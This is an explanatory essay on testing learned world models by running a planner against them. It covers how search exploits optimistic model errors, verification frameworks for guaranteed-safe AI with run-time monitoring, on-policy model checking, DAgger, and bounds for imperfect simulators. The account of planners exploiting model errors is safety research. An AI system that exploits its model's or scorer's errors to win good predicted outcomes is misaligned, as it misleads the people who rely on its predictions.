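# Using a deployed planner to search for errors in its own world model

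## World models, planners and the idea of testing one with the other

A world model is a program or a learned network that predicts what happens after an action in a given state. A planner is a search procedure that chooses actions by comparing the outcomes the world model predicts. Robot controllers, game programs and some AI agents combine the two. The planner generates candidate plans, the world model predicts the result of each, and the system carries out the plan with the best predicted result. This lets the system evaluate actions without taking them. A known weakness is that a planner that searches hard for plans with good predicted results tends to choose plans whose results the world model overestimates.

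One proposal uses that tendency to find errors before deployment. Developers run the planner against its own world model, check the plans it picks against the real system or a trusted simulator, and repair the model wherever its predictions don't match. A large world model may have many errors, and the planner's choices point to the ones that would have mattered. However, a planner searches for good outcomes while a tester searches for errors, and it is not obvious that the two searches lead to the same places, even when they use the same algorithm.

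### Predicting and choosing

A world model can be a few pages of code with the rules of a game written out by hand, or a neural network trained on video. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of safety problems in the area, defines world models by their function. The model condenses the history of observations and actions into an internal state. From that state and a candidate action, it produces a probability distribution over the next state, along with any quantities a planner uses to evaluate that next state, such as a reward or a safety cost. The internal state need not match the physical one, and the model may predict one step ahead or many.

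*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls the world model descriptive and the planner normative, because only the planner has an objective. Keeping them separate lets an engineer replace either one without changing the other. It also lets the engineer ask whether a failure came from the predicted dynamics, the objective or the search.

A planner also needs candidate actions or plans, which many planners draw at random from a probability distribution called the proposal distribution. The cross-entropy method (CEM), a common choice in robotics, samples a few hundred action sequences, scores each with the world model, keeps the highest-scoring ones, refits the proposal distribution to them and samples again. After a few dozen rounds, the distribution is concentrated around plans that score highly under the model.

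The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that errors in a learned model are especially troublesome inside an optimisation. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) explain why in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* A candidate plan can score well because it is good or because the model underestimates its cost, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Suppose a thousand candidate plans are all worth exactly 0, and the model's prediction for each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest prediction, which will be about 3.2 on average. With ten candidates it would be about 1.5. So the more plans the planner searches, the more it overestimates the one it picks, even though the model has no overall bias. Real models probably make similar errors on similar plans, which makes the problem worse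 for a method like CEM, because each round samples closer to the plans that scored well in the round before.

### What a proof about the model is worth

Anyone who wants to prove that an AI system is safe faces the same problem. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a framework with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or at least a bound on the probability that it fails to.

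A verifier needs a world model to assess harm, because harm depends on what a system's outputs lead to. Without one, it can only establish which outputs follow which inputs. For a self-driving car, one of the paper's examples, the specification is a rulebook for driving, and the world model is a set of scenarios with formal models of the car's components, other road users, the road layout and the weather. A proof then covers the car in those scenarios.

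The guarantee, in the paper's own definition, holds "with respect to the world model". The definition adds a demanding condition: the model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, allow for more than can really happen. How far anyone can meet that condition depends on where the model comes from, and the paper ranks the options:

- Level 0 has no explicit model.
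- Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2 is a machine-learned generator of causal models, which developers can test by seeing whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have made.
- Level 3 consists of causal models that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4 consists of models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law.
- Level 5 dispenses with the model by requiring the specification to hold in every possible world.

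The learned networks that robot planners search through would seem to belong at level 1.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a way to weaken a proof's guarantee to allow for errors in the model. Suppose a proof shows that a policy, a rule that gives the action in each state, satisfies the specification in the model over $n$ steps. If there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, the policy should satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, this bound is about 90% over 100 steps and about 37% over 1,000.

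The arithmetic applies only if $\varepsilon$ describes the steps that the system will actually take. Developers often estimate a model's error on recorded data, which may come from another controller or an older version of the same one. A planner chooses the plans with the best predicted outcomes, and errors that make a plan look better than it is are over-represented among those plans. An error rate of 0.1% on recorded driving is therefore weak evidence about the error rate along the plans that a strong search picks out.

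*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) shows that a world model can work without being correct. In the study, large language models wrote world models of games and of open-ended situations, which is one of the approaches that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. Of 135 game models, 134 passed a mechanical validity audit, but only 28 exactly matched the reference model. The game models tended to include structure that the game lacks, while most models of open-ended situations left out structure that belonged there.

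Safety quantities such as reachability (which states a system can get to) and reversibility (whether it can get back) are computed from the world model. If the model of an auction includes a bid level that doesn't exist, the answer changes, and even a correct planner can't make up for the error. The benchmark is small and hand-made, and its percentages describe only that benchmark.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, but somebody still has to check those assumptions. They suggest doing this partly at run time, by monitoring the deployed system for signs that the world model is inaccurate and disabling the system when they appear. Systems like cars that cannot simply switch off would need a trustworthy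 backup. Such a monitor finds an error when the deployed system encounters it. Running the planner beforehand is an attempt to find the same errors sooner, in a setting where they do less harm.

### The test, and the three choices inside it

The procedure is simple to state:

1. Fix a start state, a goal and a search budget, and run the planner on the world model exactly as it will run in deployment.
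2. Take the plan it picks, and perhaps some of the runners-up.
3. Carry out the plan in a reference environment, meaning the real system or a simulator that the developers take as the truth, or check its predicted steps there one at a time.
4. Where prediction and outcome differ, repair the model, by retraining it on the new data or by correcting the faulty rule.
5. Run the planner again, because it may now pick something else, and stop when its plans come out as predicted.

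Tian and colleagues carry out the steps up to the comparison for robot planners. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that plays a game through a plan executor, which stops at the first wrong prediction. Control theorists have proved results about this general kind of repair loop.

Every version of the test has a proposer that supplies plans, a score that ranks them, and a judge that determines whether a prediction was right. These are easy to confuse because a planner comes with its own proposer and score. Separating them makes it possible to see which of them other tests change.

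| Test | Proposer | Score | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the planner on its own model | The deployed planner | Predicted value | Reference environment |
| Accuracy on held-out recordings | Whatever controller made the recordings | None | The recordings |
| Error-hunting search | Any search algorithm, possibly the planner's own | Size of the gap between prediction and outcome | Reference environment |
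| On-policy model checking | One fixed policy | None; the check covers every state the policy can reach | None |

A learned model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on what proposes the test candidates. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studied simulated robots whose planner maximises a scorer learned from preference labels. For a drawer task, a scorer trained on 500 labels had an accuracy of 0.88 on held-out data, but its correlation with the true reward was 0.07 on the 256 candidates that the planner proposed. For the hopper, a jumping robot, the per-step correlation was only 0.08 on the labelled data but 0.66 on the planner's proposals. The held-out check thus overrated the first scorer and underrated the second. The paper concludes that a scorer can be checked only where it will be optimised. These were models of reward, not dynamics, so applying the lesson to world models is an inference,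 but it fits a remark by Wang and colleagues that a planner's search distribution determines which parts of the learned dynamics matter most.

The score decides what the search costs. To rank candidates by predicted value, a planner needs only the world model, and the reference environment comes in once, for the winner. An error-hunting search ranks candidates by disagreement between model and reference, so it needs the reference outcome of every candidate it ranks, or some estimate of it. That is affordable in a fast simulator and hopeless on a physical robot that takes a minute per attempt. (Some researchers train an adversary with the model's error as its reward, which spreads the cost over training.)

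An error in the score can also be mistaken for one that a particular search exploits. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners, some gradient-based and some sampling-based, on the same learned models. It measured optimism as a plan's predicted return minus the return that followed. The suspicion was that the gradient-based planner might exploit the model more, but every planner was optimistic by a similar amount, 2.05 to 2.19 at a planning horizon of 10 steps and 2.41 to 2.56 at 30. All the planners added a learned estimate of value beyond the horizon, and the method used to fit that estimate is biased upwards by design. Changing the planner could hardly reveal this error, because it was in a part of the score that all of them used.

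The reference used to test a world model has to be independent of it. Wang and colleagues argue that, in general, using a model to evaluate an AI system gives useful evidence only if the evaluator is sufficiently independent and its simulated conditions cover the ones that matter. If the reference is a learned simulator trained on the same recordings as the world model, both may have the same gap. Their predictions will then agree, and the world model will pass the test despite its error. A physics simulator is a better reference because its assumptions can be written down and inspected, but it is still a model.

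*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper about software agents, argues that every addition to a model raises the question of whether the enlarged model is faithful. Testing can therefore narrow the gap between model and world, but it can't certify that the gap is closed unless the world has explicit bounds, as a board game does and a street does not.

### Checking a policy inside the model

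On-policy model checking, a technique from formal verification, sounds similar to the proposal but is used for a different question. The verifier starts from a fixed policy, builds only the model states that the policy can reach, and checks a property on them.

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. If the choice of action is left open, the process branches at every state, and a checker may have to store more states than any computer's memory can hold. A fixed policy removes this choice and reduces the process to a Markov chain, in which each state has one set of transition probabilities.

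*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that does this for neural network policies. The tool starts at the initial state and queries the policy for its action there. It builds a chain by adding every state that the action can lead to, then doing the same for each new state until none are left. It then passes the finished chain to Storm, an existing model checker, which computes the exact probability of an event such as running out of fuel.

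One of the tool's test problems is a taxi that must deliver passengers without emptying its tank. The full model has 8,576 states and 39,608 transitions. Under the trained policy there are 252 states and 507 transitions, and the probability of an empty tank is 0.

The reduction in model size varies widely. *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of platelet orders at a Dutch blood bank that uses the same tool, cut a model from 1,684,220 states to 5,209 and found a 2.9% probability that the policy would let the stock run out within 200 steps. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), the trained policy could reach all 717 states of the model, so only the number of transitions fell, from 112,821 to 35,045.

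None of these checks can show that the model is wrong, because every transition in the Markov chain is copied from the model. The result describes the policy and the model together and is not checked against anything outside the model. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) state in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that verification over many steps assumes that the dynamics are known or that a conservative approximation of them exists.

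The blood-bank model shows what such a check misses. It cuts off daily demand at 20 units, so the 2.9% leaves out days with higher demand. Gross's sepsis policy reaches a survival probability of 0.8751, the best any policy can achieve in that model. But the model groups patients into 716 clusters and takes its probabilities from about 17,000 records of treatment between 2001 and 2012, and Gross warns that verified policies may not carry over to real clinics. The original tool accepts two models of the same environment, one for training the policy and one for verifying it, and assumes no formal relation between them. Comparing the two would test a model, but the tool leaves it to the user to ensure that they agree.

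On-policy checking can still shorten the list of transitions to compare with reality. Anyone who wants to compare the taxi model with a real taxi, and cares only about this policy, has 507 transitions to check instead of 39,608. However, the list covers only states that the policy can reach according to the model. If a real taxi can skid into a state that the model treats as unreachable, the list omits that state, which may be the one most worth checking. Executing the policy in a reference environment is not limited to states the model treats as reachable, but it covers only the runs that someone carries out.

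### Four plans

The difference between searching for good plans and searching for errors is easiest to see in symbols. For each plan $p$, let $V(p)$ be its true value and $\hat V(p)$ the value that the world model predicts. Then

$$\hat V(p) = V(p) + e(p),$$

where $e(p)$ is the model's error. A positive error is optimistic: the plan looks better than it is. A negative one is pessimistic. Within its reach, meaning the plans that a search examines for a given start, goal and budget, the planner picks the plan with the largest $V(p) + e(p)$. An error-hunter picks the plan with the largest $|e(p)|$. The planner does favour optimistic errors, but it trades them off against true value, and it avoids pessimistic ones.

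Here is an invented example with four plans.

| Plan | Predicted value | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 2 | +6 |
| C | 3 | 9 | −6 |
| D | 5 | −50 | +55 |

The planner picks B, for which the world model predicts 8, but the result is 2. The developers correct the prediction for B to 2 and run the planner again. It now picks A, for which the model predicts 6, and the result is 6. The test passes, so the loop stops.

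The predictions for C and D are as wrong as they were at the start. D has by far the largest error, so a search for errors would have found it first. The planner never executed D because A always looked better, and it never executed C because almost every other option looked better.

How much does the leftover error cost? Call the planner's choice $\hat p$ and the truly best plan $p^*$. The planner preferred $\hat p$, so $V(\hat p) + e(\hat p) \ge V(p^*) + e(p^*)$, and rearranging gives

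$$V(p^*) - V(\hat p) \le e(\hat p) - e(p^*).$$

The loss can be no larger than the amount by which the model overestimates the chosen plan plus the amount by which it underestimates the best one. Before the repair, the bound is 6 + 6 = 12 and the actual loss is 9 − 2 = 7. Once the test passes, the error on the chosen plan is zero and only the underestimate of C remains, so the bound is 6 and the actual loss is 3. A passed test therefore rules out a worse result than the model predicted for that plan. It does not show that the plan is the best available, and repeating the test under the same conditions will never uncover the error about C.

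*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) suggests that leftover errors like these are normal. It defines two models of the same environment as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order. This is broader than the usual sense of model exploitation, in which a planner picks a plan because the model overrates it, since underrating a plan can also reverse a ranking. In the example, four of the six possible pairs start out reversed, and three are still reversed when the test passes.

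The paper proves that, over the set of all non-stationary policies (those whose rule may change with time), a model must rank some pair in the wrong order unless it rates every policy the same or orders them all exactly as reality does. So a model that ties only some of the policies that really differ must also reverse a pair. The result doesn't bound the size of these reversals, but the paper also derives a horizon within which they stay below a chosen size. A repair loop can still pursue the more modest goal of ranking the best policies correctly in the conditions where the planner will work.

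For that aim, the example supports using the planner to search for errors. Developers have limited time for repairs, and fixing D first, as an error-hunter would recommend, changes nothing in deployment because the planner still picks B and gets 2. Fixing B raises the outcome to 6. As long as A, B, C and D are the only options, the error about D does no harm, and the error about C makes the planner miss an opportunity.

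Suppose A becomes unavailable after deployment, say because a road has closed. The planner compares B at 2, C at 3 and D at 5, picks D and gets −50. The table shows what it gets after each possible repair.

| Repairs made | All plans available | A unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| None | B, gets 2 | B, gets 2 |
| B only (the planner's test) | A, gets 6 | D, gets −50 |
| D only (the error-hunter's first find) | B, gets 2 | B, gets 2 |
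| B and D | A, gets 6 | C, gets 9 |

When A is unavailable, the planner does far worse with the repaired model than with the original. The original model overestimated B, which kept the planner from choosing D, and the repair removed that error. This result depends on the chosen numbers, but they describe a situation that is not unusual, in which a mediocre plan looks excellent and a terrible one looks acceptable.

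The closing of A represents several kinds of change. A new start state or goal can lead the planner to different plans, and so can a larger search budget if the developers tested with a small one to save time. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* points out that the world can also drift, so that a model that was adequate when tested no longer is. In the example, correcting B left the other three predictions unchanged, but retraining a neural network on the outcome of B can also raise or lower its predictions for A, C and D.

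Developers can include a change they foresee in the test. If they remove A and run the planner again in the simulator, it picks D, and they find the error of 55 without any real-world harm. After they repair that error, the planner picks C, expects 3 and gets 9, which reveals the pessimistic error. Once they correct C and restore A, the planner picks C and gets the 9 that was available all along. The deployed planner has then found every error in the model using its ordinary score, but only because somebody thought to test it with the road closed.

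## Repairing a model by running the controller it recommends

Control engineers ran a version of this test long before anyone proved results about it. To design a helicopter controller, they would record some flights, fit a model of the dynamics to the recordings (a step called system identification), compute the best controller for that model and fly it. If it flew badly, they collected more data where the model needed it, refitted the model and computed a new controller. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this cycle into an algorithm and proved bounds on the final controller's performance. In their setting, the controller is a policy, and the planner is whatever procedure computes the best policy for a given model.

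### A teacher, then a series of failures

They extended a method that Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, had analysed seven years earlier:

1. A teacher, such as a human pilot, demonstrates the task while the system records states and actions.
2. Fit a model to all the recordings so far, and compute a near-optimal policy for that model.
3. Run the policy on the real system. Stop if it does about as well as the teacher. Otherwise add the new recordings to the data and go back to step 2.

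After the demonstration, every run tries to perform the task well. By contrast, E3, the leading algorithm of the time, steered the system towards states that the model still predicted badly, until the model was accurate wherever the system could go. Abbeel and Ng considered this unusable on a helicopter. Their first crash happened when a human pilot explored the limits of the flight envelope too aggressively and the rotor head came apart in mid-air. They had flown dozens of policies that aimed at good performance, and none had ever moved the controls so abruptly. This experience comes from one research programme, and a controller that exploits a model error can crash too. Still, it is a practical argument for letting the planner choose the tests when the reference environment is a real machine.

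The cycle provably ends. The teacher's recordings make the model accurate about the teacher's own way of doing the task. The new policy is the best one in the model, so its predicted performance is at least as good as the teacher's. If it then does clearly worse than the teacher in reality, the prediction was too high, so the policy must have passed through states and actions that the model gets wrong. Each failure therefore produces data where the model is wrong, and the model can improve in this way only a limited number of times before it has no such errors left.

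The resulting policy is nearly as good as the teacher's or better, but it may be far from optimal. Abbeel and Ng remark that even bad demonstrations are enough if they pass through the good parts of the state space.

All this assumes that some setting of the model's parameters describes the real system exactly, which is rarely true. The proof covers a table with an entry for every state and action, and dynamics that are linear in known features. When the assumption holds, more data from one region never makes the model worse in another. Ross and Bagnell drop the assumption, which is what "agnostic" in their title refers to.

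### What it costs to collect the data once

They start with the simplest method, which they call Batch. The developers choose an exploration distribution, meaning a distribution of states and actions from which to collect data. It might come from an expert's flights, from an existing controller or from random inputs. They sample transitions from it, fit the best model they can, compute the policy $\hat\pi$ for that model, and deploy it. For any other policy $\pi'$ that one cares to compare it with,

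$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi') + \epsilon_{\text{oc}} + \frac{c(\hat\pi) + c(\pi')}{2}\, H\, \epsilon_{\text{prd}}.$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of running $\pi$ on the real system, with each later step discounted by a factor $\gamma$. Lower is better, so an optimistic error here is an underestimate of cost.
- $\epsilon_{\text{oc}}$ is how much cheaper $\pi'$ is than $\hat\pi$ according to the model. It is zero or negative if the planner has found the model's true optimum.
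- $\epsilon_{\text{prd}}$ is the model's average prediction error on the exploration distribution. For one state and action, the error is the sum over next states of the gap between true and predicted probability, which lies between 0 and 2.
- $c(\pi)$ measures mismatch. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often $\pi$ visits a pair and how often the exploration distribution does.
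- $H$ equals $\gamma C/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $C$ is the range of the one-step cost. It converts one-step prediction errors into errors in total cost.

If the learned policy spends 20% of its time in a condition that makes up 1% of the exploration data, $c(\hat\pi)$ is at least 20. If the exploration data never include that condition, $c(\hat\pi)$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

Of the two mismatch terms, $c(\pi')$ is unavoidable, because a method cannot compete with policies that visit regions it has hardly sampled. The term for the learned policy, $c(\hat\pi)$, arises because the data are collected before that policy is known. Ross and Bagnell expect the worst case to occur in practice through model exploitation, since the model may badly underestimate the cost where data are sparse.

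The developers can hedge by exploring uniformly, but the mismatch can then be as large as the number of state-action pairs. The inequality can't be tightened in general, because its two sides are equal in some constructed cases.

### Half the data from the current policy

The iterative method takes its name, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), from an earlier algorithm for imitating experts. It runs as follows:

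1. Start from a first guess at the model and compute its best policy.
2. Collect a batch of transitions. For each one, toss a fair coin. On heads, draw a state and action from the exploration distribution and record what the real system does next. On tails, run the current policy from the start, stop at a random moment and record the last transition.
3. Add the batch to all earlier batches and refit the model to the whole collection.
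4. Compute the best policy for the new model, and return to step 2.

After $N$ rounds there are $N$ policies. Let $\bar\pi$ be the mixture that picks one of them at random at the start of each run and sticks to it. Then, for any comparison policy $\pi'$,

$$J(\bar\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi') + \bar\epsilon_{\text{oc}} + c(\pi')\, H\, (\bar\epsilon_{\text{mdl}} + \bar\epsilon_{\text{rgt}}),$$

and the best single policy of the $N$ is at least as good as the mixture. Here $\bar\epsilon_{\text{oc}}$ is the planner's shortfall averaged over the rounds, and $\bar\epsilon_{\text{mdl}}$ is the error that the best model of the chosen type would make on the pooled data. The last term, $\bar\epsilon_{\text{rgt}}$, is the regret: how much worse the successive models did on each new batch than that best model would have done. With a suitable fitting method it shrinks to zero as the rounds go on.

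The learned policy's mismatch ratio does not appear in DAgger's bound. Both bounds rest on the fact that the difference in real cost between two policies is at most the planner's shortfall plus $H$ times the model's average error over an even blend of the states and actions that the two policies visit. Batch trains on neither policy's states, so its bound includes a ratio for each. DAgger takes half its data from the current policy, which covers that policy's half of the blend without a ratio. The exploration data has to stand in for the half that comes from $\pi'$, so the ratio $c(\pi')$ remains.

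This matches the earlier inequality for single plans, where the loss was at most the overestimate of the chosen plan plus the underestimate of the best one. Running the current policy exposes the overestimate, but only the exploration data can expose the underestimate, because a policy that the model underrates is never run.

An invented example shows why the proportion matters. A delivery planner can choose between a 75 km motorway with a true speed of 90 km/h and a ferry route with a known 60-minute wait followed by 30 km of slow road at 30 km/h. The motorway actually takes 50 minutes and the ferry route takes 120. The planner's world model stores a single speed for all roads, which it fits as the average of all recorded speeds.

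Suppose the first guess is 30 km/h. The model then predicts 150 minutes by motorway and 120 by ferry, so the planner takes the ferry and arrives in 120 minutes, as predicted. If all the data comes from the planner's own trips, the fitted speed stays at 30 km/h and the planner keeps taking the ferry. If half the data instead comes from an exploration distribution that covers the motorway, the fitted speed rises to 60 km/h. The predictions become 75 minutes by motorway and 90 by ferry, and the planner takes the motorway. If only 2% of the data came from the motorway, the fitted speed would be 31.2 km/h and the planner would still take the ferry. It switches to the motorway once more than a quarter of the data comes from there.

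If the model had stored one speed per road, a single motorway trip would have permanently corrected its motorway speed. Abbeel and Ng assumed a model of this kind, so their method needs to consult the teacher only at the start. When a model can't fit all the data at once, refitting favours whatever makes up most of the dataset. Ross and Bagnell call the even balance between exploration data and the policy's own data crucial because, if the exploration share is small, refitting can select a model that fits the policy's data better but the exploration data poorly.

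The bound is useful for showing which quantities matter and which don't, but it is numerically loose. With a discount of 0.99 and one-step costs between 0 and 1, total cost cannot exceed 100, while $H$ is 9,900. Even with perfect coverage, the bound rules nothing out until the average prediction error falls below about 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 2.

DAgger's failures are also easier to diagnose than Batch's, which can occur even when the fitting error is very low. If DAgger fails even though the planner worked properly, then no model of the chosen type fits the pooled data well. Developers can see this from the fitting error, and the remedy is a richer model.

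One practical complication is that the planner has to solve the model again in every round. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (2023) points out that, in the worst case, the number of simulated steps this takes grows exponentially with the length of the task. Ross and Bagnell suggest starting each search from the previous solution, since the model often changes little between rounds.

The other is the choice of which policy to ship. The last one has seen the most data and often did as well as any in their experiments, but they guarantee that it performs well only if the distribution of states visited by successive policies converges. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, a later analysis of a related method, gives a simple example in which the sequence of policies diverges. So the policy from round 41 may fail even if the one from round 40 passed its test.

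### Hovering and the nose-in funnel

Ross and Bagnell tested the method on Abbeel and Ng's helicopter simulator, which has 21 numbers for the state and 4 for the controls. One task was to hover in strong random disturbances. The other was the nose-in funnel, in which the helicopter circles a vertical axis at fixed speed and distance with its nose pointing inwards, for four full turns. They ran the hover task with and without a delay of one time step in the controls. The delay matters for the theory because no model that uses only the current state can describe it, so the true system is certainly not among the candidates.

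| Task | Transitions per round | Rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover, no delay | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Hover, delay of one step | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Nose-in funnel | 500 | 100 | 50,000 |

The results are averages over 20 runs with different random seeds. The models were linear, with separate coefficients at each time step for the funnel. The three exploration distributions were small random perturbations around the desired trajectory, an expert controller's flights, and the same expert's flights with noise added to its controls.

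DAgger beat Batch with every exploration distribution on both tasks, and it was less sensitive to the choice of distribution. In each hover setting, DAgger performed well with all three distributions, given enough rounds, while Batch performed well with only one. DAgger also did well with every distribution on the funnel. Developers rarely know beforehand which exploration data will work, so this robustness may matter more than the difference in final cost.

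On hover, DAgger also ended up outperforming the expert. The expert controller came from a linear approximation around the hover point, and disturbances kept pushing the helicopter to states where that approximation was poorer. DAgger fitted its linear model to the states its own policy visited, so its approximation was better there.

Abbeel and Ng's method, with expert data in the first round only, improved on the initial policy and then reached a plateau. On the funnel it improved only slightly. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the lack of exploration, in the form of expert demonstrations, after the first round. If each round adds 100 transitions and only the first 100 come from the expert, the expert's share of the data after 50 rounds is 2%, which supports their explanation. The comparison with the version of DAgger that uses the same expert also supports it, since the main difference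 is that DAgger keeps collecting expert data after the first round. The ferry planner would probably plateau too, because its predictions are fine for the route it takes, so data from its own runs would not change its plan.

The "real system" in these experiments was a simulator, however, and the expert controller came from linearising that simulator's true dynamics, which a developer would not have for an unknown machine. A human pilot could replace the expert controller. Sampling perturbed states along the desired trajectory would be harder to do on a real machine, because it appears to require placing the helicopter in a chosen state in mid-manoeuvre. Hover training runs were also cut short whenever the helicopter strayed too far, which is easy in simulation.

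### One missing gate

*PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (Jiang, 2018) studies how useful an almost entirely correct simulator is when the developers have no expert and no exploration distribution. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard guarantee in learning theory that a result is nearly optimal with high probability. The simulator has the same states, actions and rewards as the real environment, but the wrong transition probabilities for some state-action pairs. In the extreme case, only one pair is wrong, and nobody knows which.

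In the worst case, such a simulator saves none of the work of learning from scratch. Jiang illustrates this with a grid in which a wall with one gate separates the agent from a star that carries the reward. A run ends when the agent hits the wall or reaches the star. The simulator is correct except that it has wall where the gate should be.

Suppose the wall has 100 segments. No policy reaches the star in the simulator, so every policy is worth 0 there and the planner has no reason to prefer one to another. Unless the policy it picks happens to go through the real gate, the result is also 0. The test then passes on the first run and the developers stop, although the model is still missing the gate that leads to the star. If they suspect a missing gate, they have to try the segments one by one, about 50 on average, just as they would without a simulator. The average grows in proportion to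 the length of the wall.

The formal proof uses a simpler construction with the same flaw. The agent makes a single choice among many actions. Each action gives a reward with probability $1/2$, except one special action that gives it with probability $1/2 + \alpha$. The simulator uses $1/2$ for all of them, so it is wrong about only one action, by $\alpha$. Finding the special action takes a number of real trials proportional to the number of actions divided by $\alpha^2$. The simulator doesn't help because it gives every action the same probability of reward.

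In both constructions the harmful error is pessimistic, like the one about plan C in the four-plan example.

Jiang shows that it is also not enough to require the simulator to be optimistic overall, so that its best plan looks at least as good as the best real plan. If the simulator's solid wall is given a gate in the wrong place, the planner immediately heads for the false gate and hits the wall. The developers correct the error, which leaves the simulator with a solid wall again. The false gate had only hidden the pessimistic error. Since anybody could draw a gate at random, a simulator can meet the requirement without holding any information about where the real gate is.

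### Simulators that stay optimistic

A stricter condition does work. When any subset of the wrong state-action pairs is corrected, the best value in the simulator must still be at least the best value in reality. Jiang calls this "always optimistic". A simulator with the true gate and four false ones meets the condition because no correction removes the true gate. The planner may walk into the wall up to four times, but the developers close a false gate each time, so the planner reaches the star by the fifth attempt.

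Developers can't check the condition directly without knowing the truth, but they may know something about how their simulator errs. A simulator that leaves out obstacles, friction or other traffic will tend to be optimistic. If it leaves out a shortcut or a capability that the system really has, it will be too pessimistic somewhere, and running the planner may never reveal the error.

The repair algorithm adds rules for stopping and repairing to the deployed-planner test. The developers stop when the policy's average reward over enough real runs comes within a set tolerance of the model's prediction. Until then, they keep running the same policy and record the next state after each state-action pair it visits. Once a pair has enough samples, they replace the model's prediction for it with the observed frequencies and compute a new policy.

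There is no exploration step at all. The analysis resembles Abbeel and Ng's. Let $\alpha$ be the final loss that the developers will accept, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. As long as the policy falls clearly short of its prediction, each run must hit wrong, not yet repaired pairs at least $\alpha/10$ times on average, so the errors run out. With $k$ wrong pairs, runs of $L$ steps and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, the number of real runs needed is, up to logarithmic factors, of the order of

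$$k\left(k + \log\tfrac{1}{\delta}\right)\frac{L^4}{\alpha^3}.$$

Repairing a simulator with five errors takes no more work in a huge environment than in a small one, because the amount of work doesn't depend on the number of states and actions.

If the always-optimistic condition fails, the algorithm still returns a policy, but guarantees only that its value is at least the lowest optimal value among the partly corrected simulators, minus $\alpha$. In the solid wall example, that optimal value is 0, so the guarantee is useless. If the real grid also has a smaller star that the simulator handles correctly, the developers can count on the small star but may never learn of the big one.

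For five wrong pairs, runs of 10 steps and $\alpha = 0.1$, the formula gives at least 250 million runs. Jiang describes the fourth power of $L$ as seemingly unreasonable and thinks the bounds can probably be tightened. The strict definition of a wrong pair is a more serious problem. With the same numbers, the proof counts a pair as wrong if its predicted probabilities are off by more than 0.0001 in total variation, a distance that runs from 0 to 1. A hand-written simulator with a few bugs could stay within that threshold almost everywhere, but a neural network would probably exceed it nearly everywhere. In that case $k$ is about the size of the whole environment and the method loses its advantage. Jiang shows that an error counts only if it changes the expected future value, which helps, but names the assumption of few errors as a major limitation.

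Many simulators are sealed software that developers can't edit. A second algorithm works without editing the simulator. It ends any simulated run that enters a pair known to be wrong, so the planner counts no further reward from there. This takes fewer runs, of the order of $L^2$ instead of $L^4$, or about 2.5 million in the example. However, the planner then avoids that pair, and the algorithm never finds out what really happens there. In one of Jiang's examples, the simulator wrongly predicts that passing through the true gate teleports the agent straight to the star. Correcting the prediction keeps the gate usable, whereas the second algorithm makes the planner avoid it, even though it is the only way through.

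The paper's last theorem bears most directly on whether to involve the planner at all. It shows that if developers collect all their real data before looking at the simulator, no method can guarantee a near-optimal policy from a number of runs that is independent of the environment's size, even when the simulator is always optimistic and wrong at only one state-action pair. For example, if two of 1,000 actions look better than the rest in the simulator and one of them really is, developers who have the simulator need to try only those two, while developers who collected their data beforehand had to spread their trials over all 1,000.

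The theorem is a strong argument against relying on recordings alone, because old data was collected without using the model to choose what to test. It doesn't show how often planning must alternate with runs on the real system. Jiang's algorithms may alternate many times, and the theorem excludes only methods that never alternate. It also doesn't show that the model's best policy is the ideal one to run, and the paper leaves open whether a better way of choosing the runs would need fewer of them.

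## Executing a robot planner's plan after every step of its search

The results from control theory explain how running a planner can repair its model, but not how often a real planner chooses a plan whose outcome its model gets wrong. Tian and colleagues measured how often this happens with three publicly released world models for robots. On one task, they traced the failures to a mistake in the training data.

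### Planning towards a picture

The three models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM, learn from recorded images and actions, without rewards. An encoder network turns each image into a set of numbers called a latent state. A predictor network takes a latent state and some actions and outputs the next latent state. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used an existing image encoder and trained only the predictor, while *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trained both parts of LeWM together.

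A task consists of two images, one of the current scene and one of the goal. The planner encodes both and searches for an action sequence $a$ with a low predicted cost,

$$\hat c(a) = \lVert \hat z_H(a) - z_g \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat z_H(a)$ is the latent state that the model predicts at the end of the sequence and $z_g$ is the latent state of the goal image.

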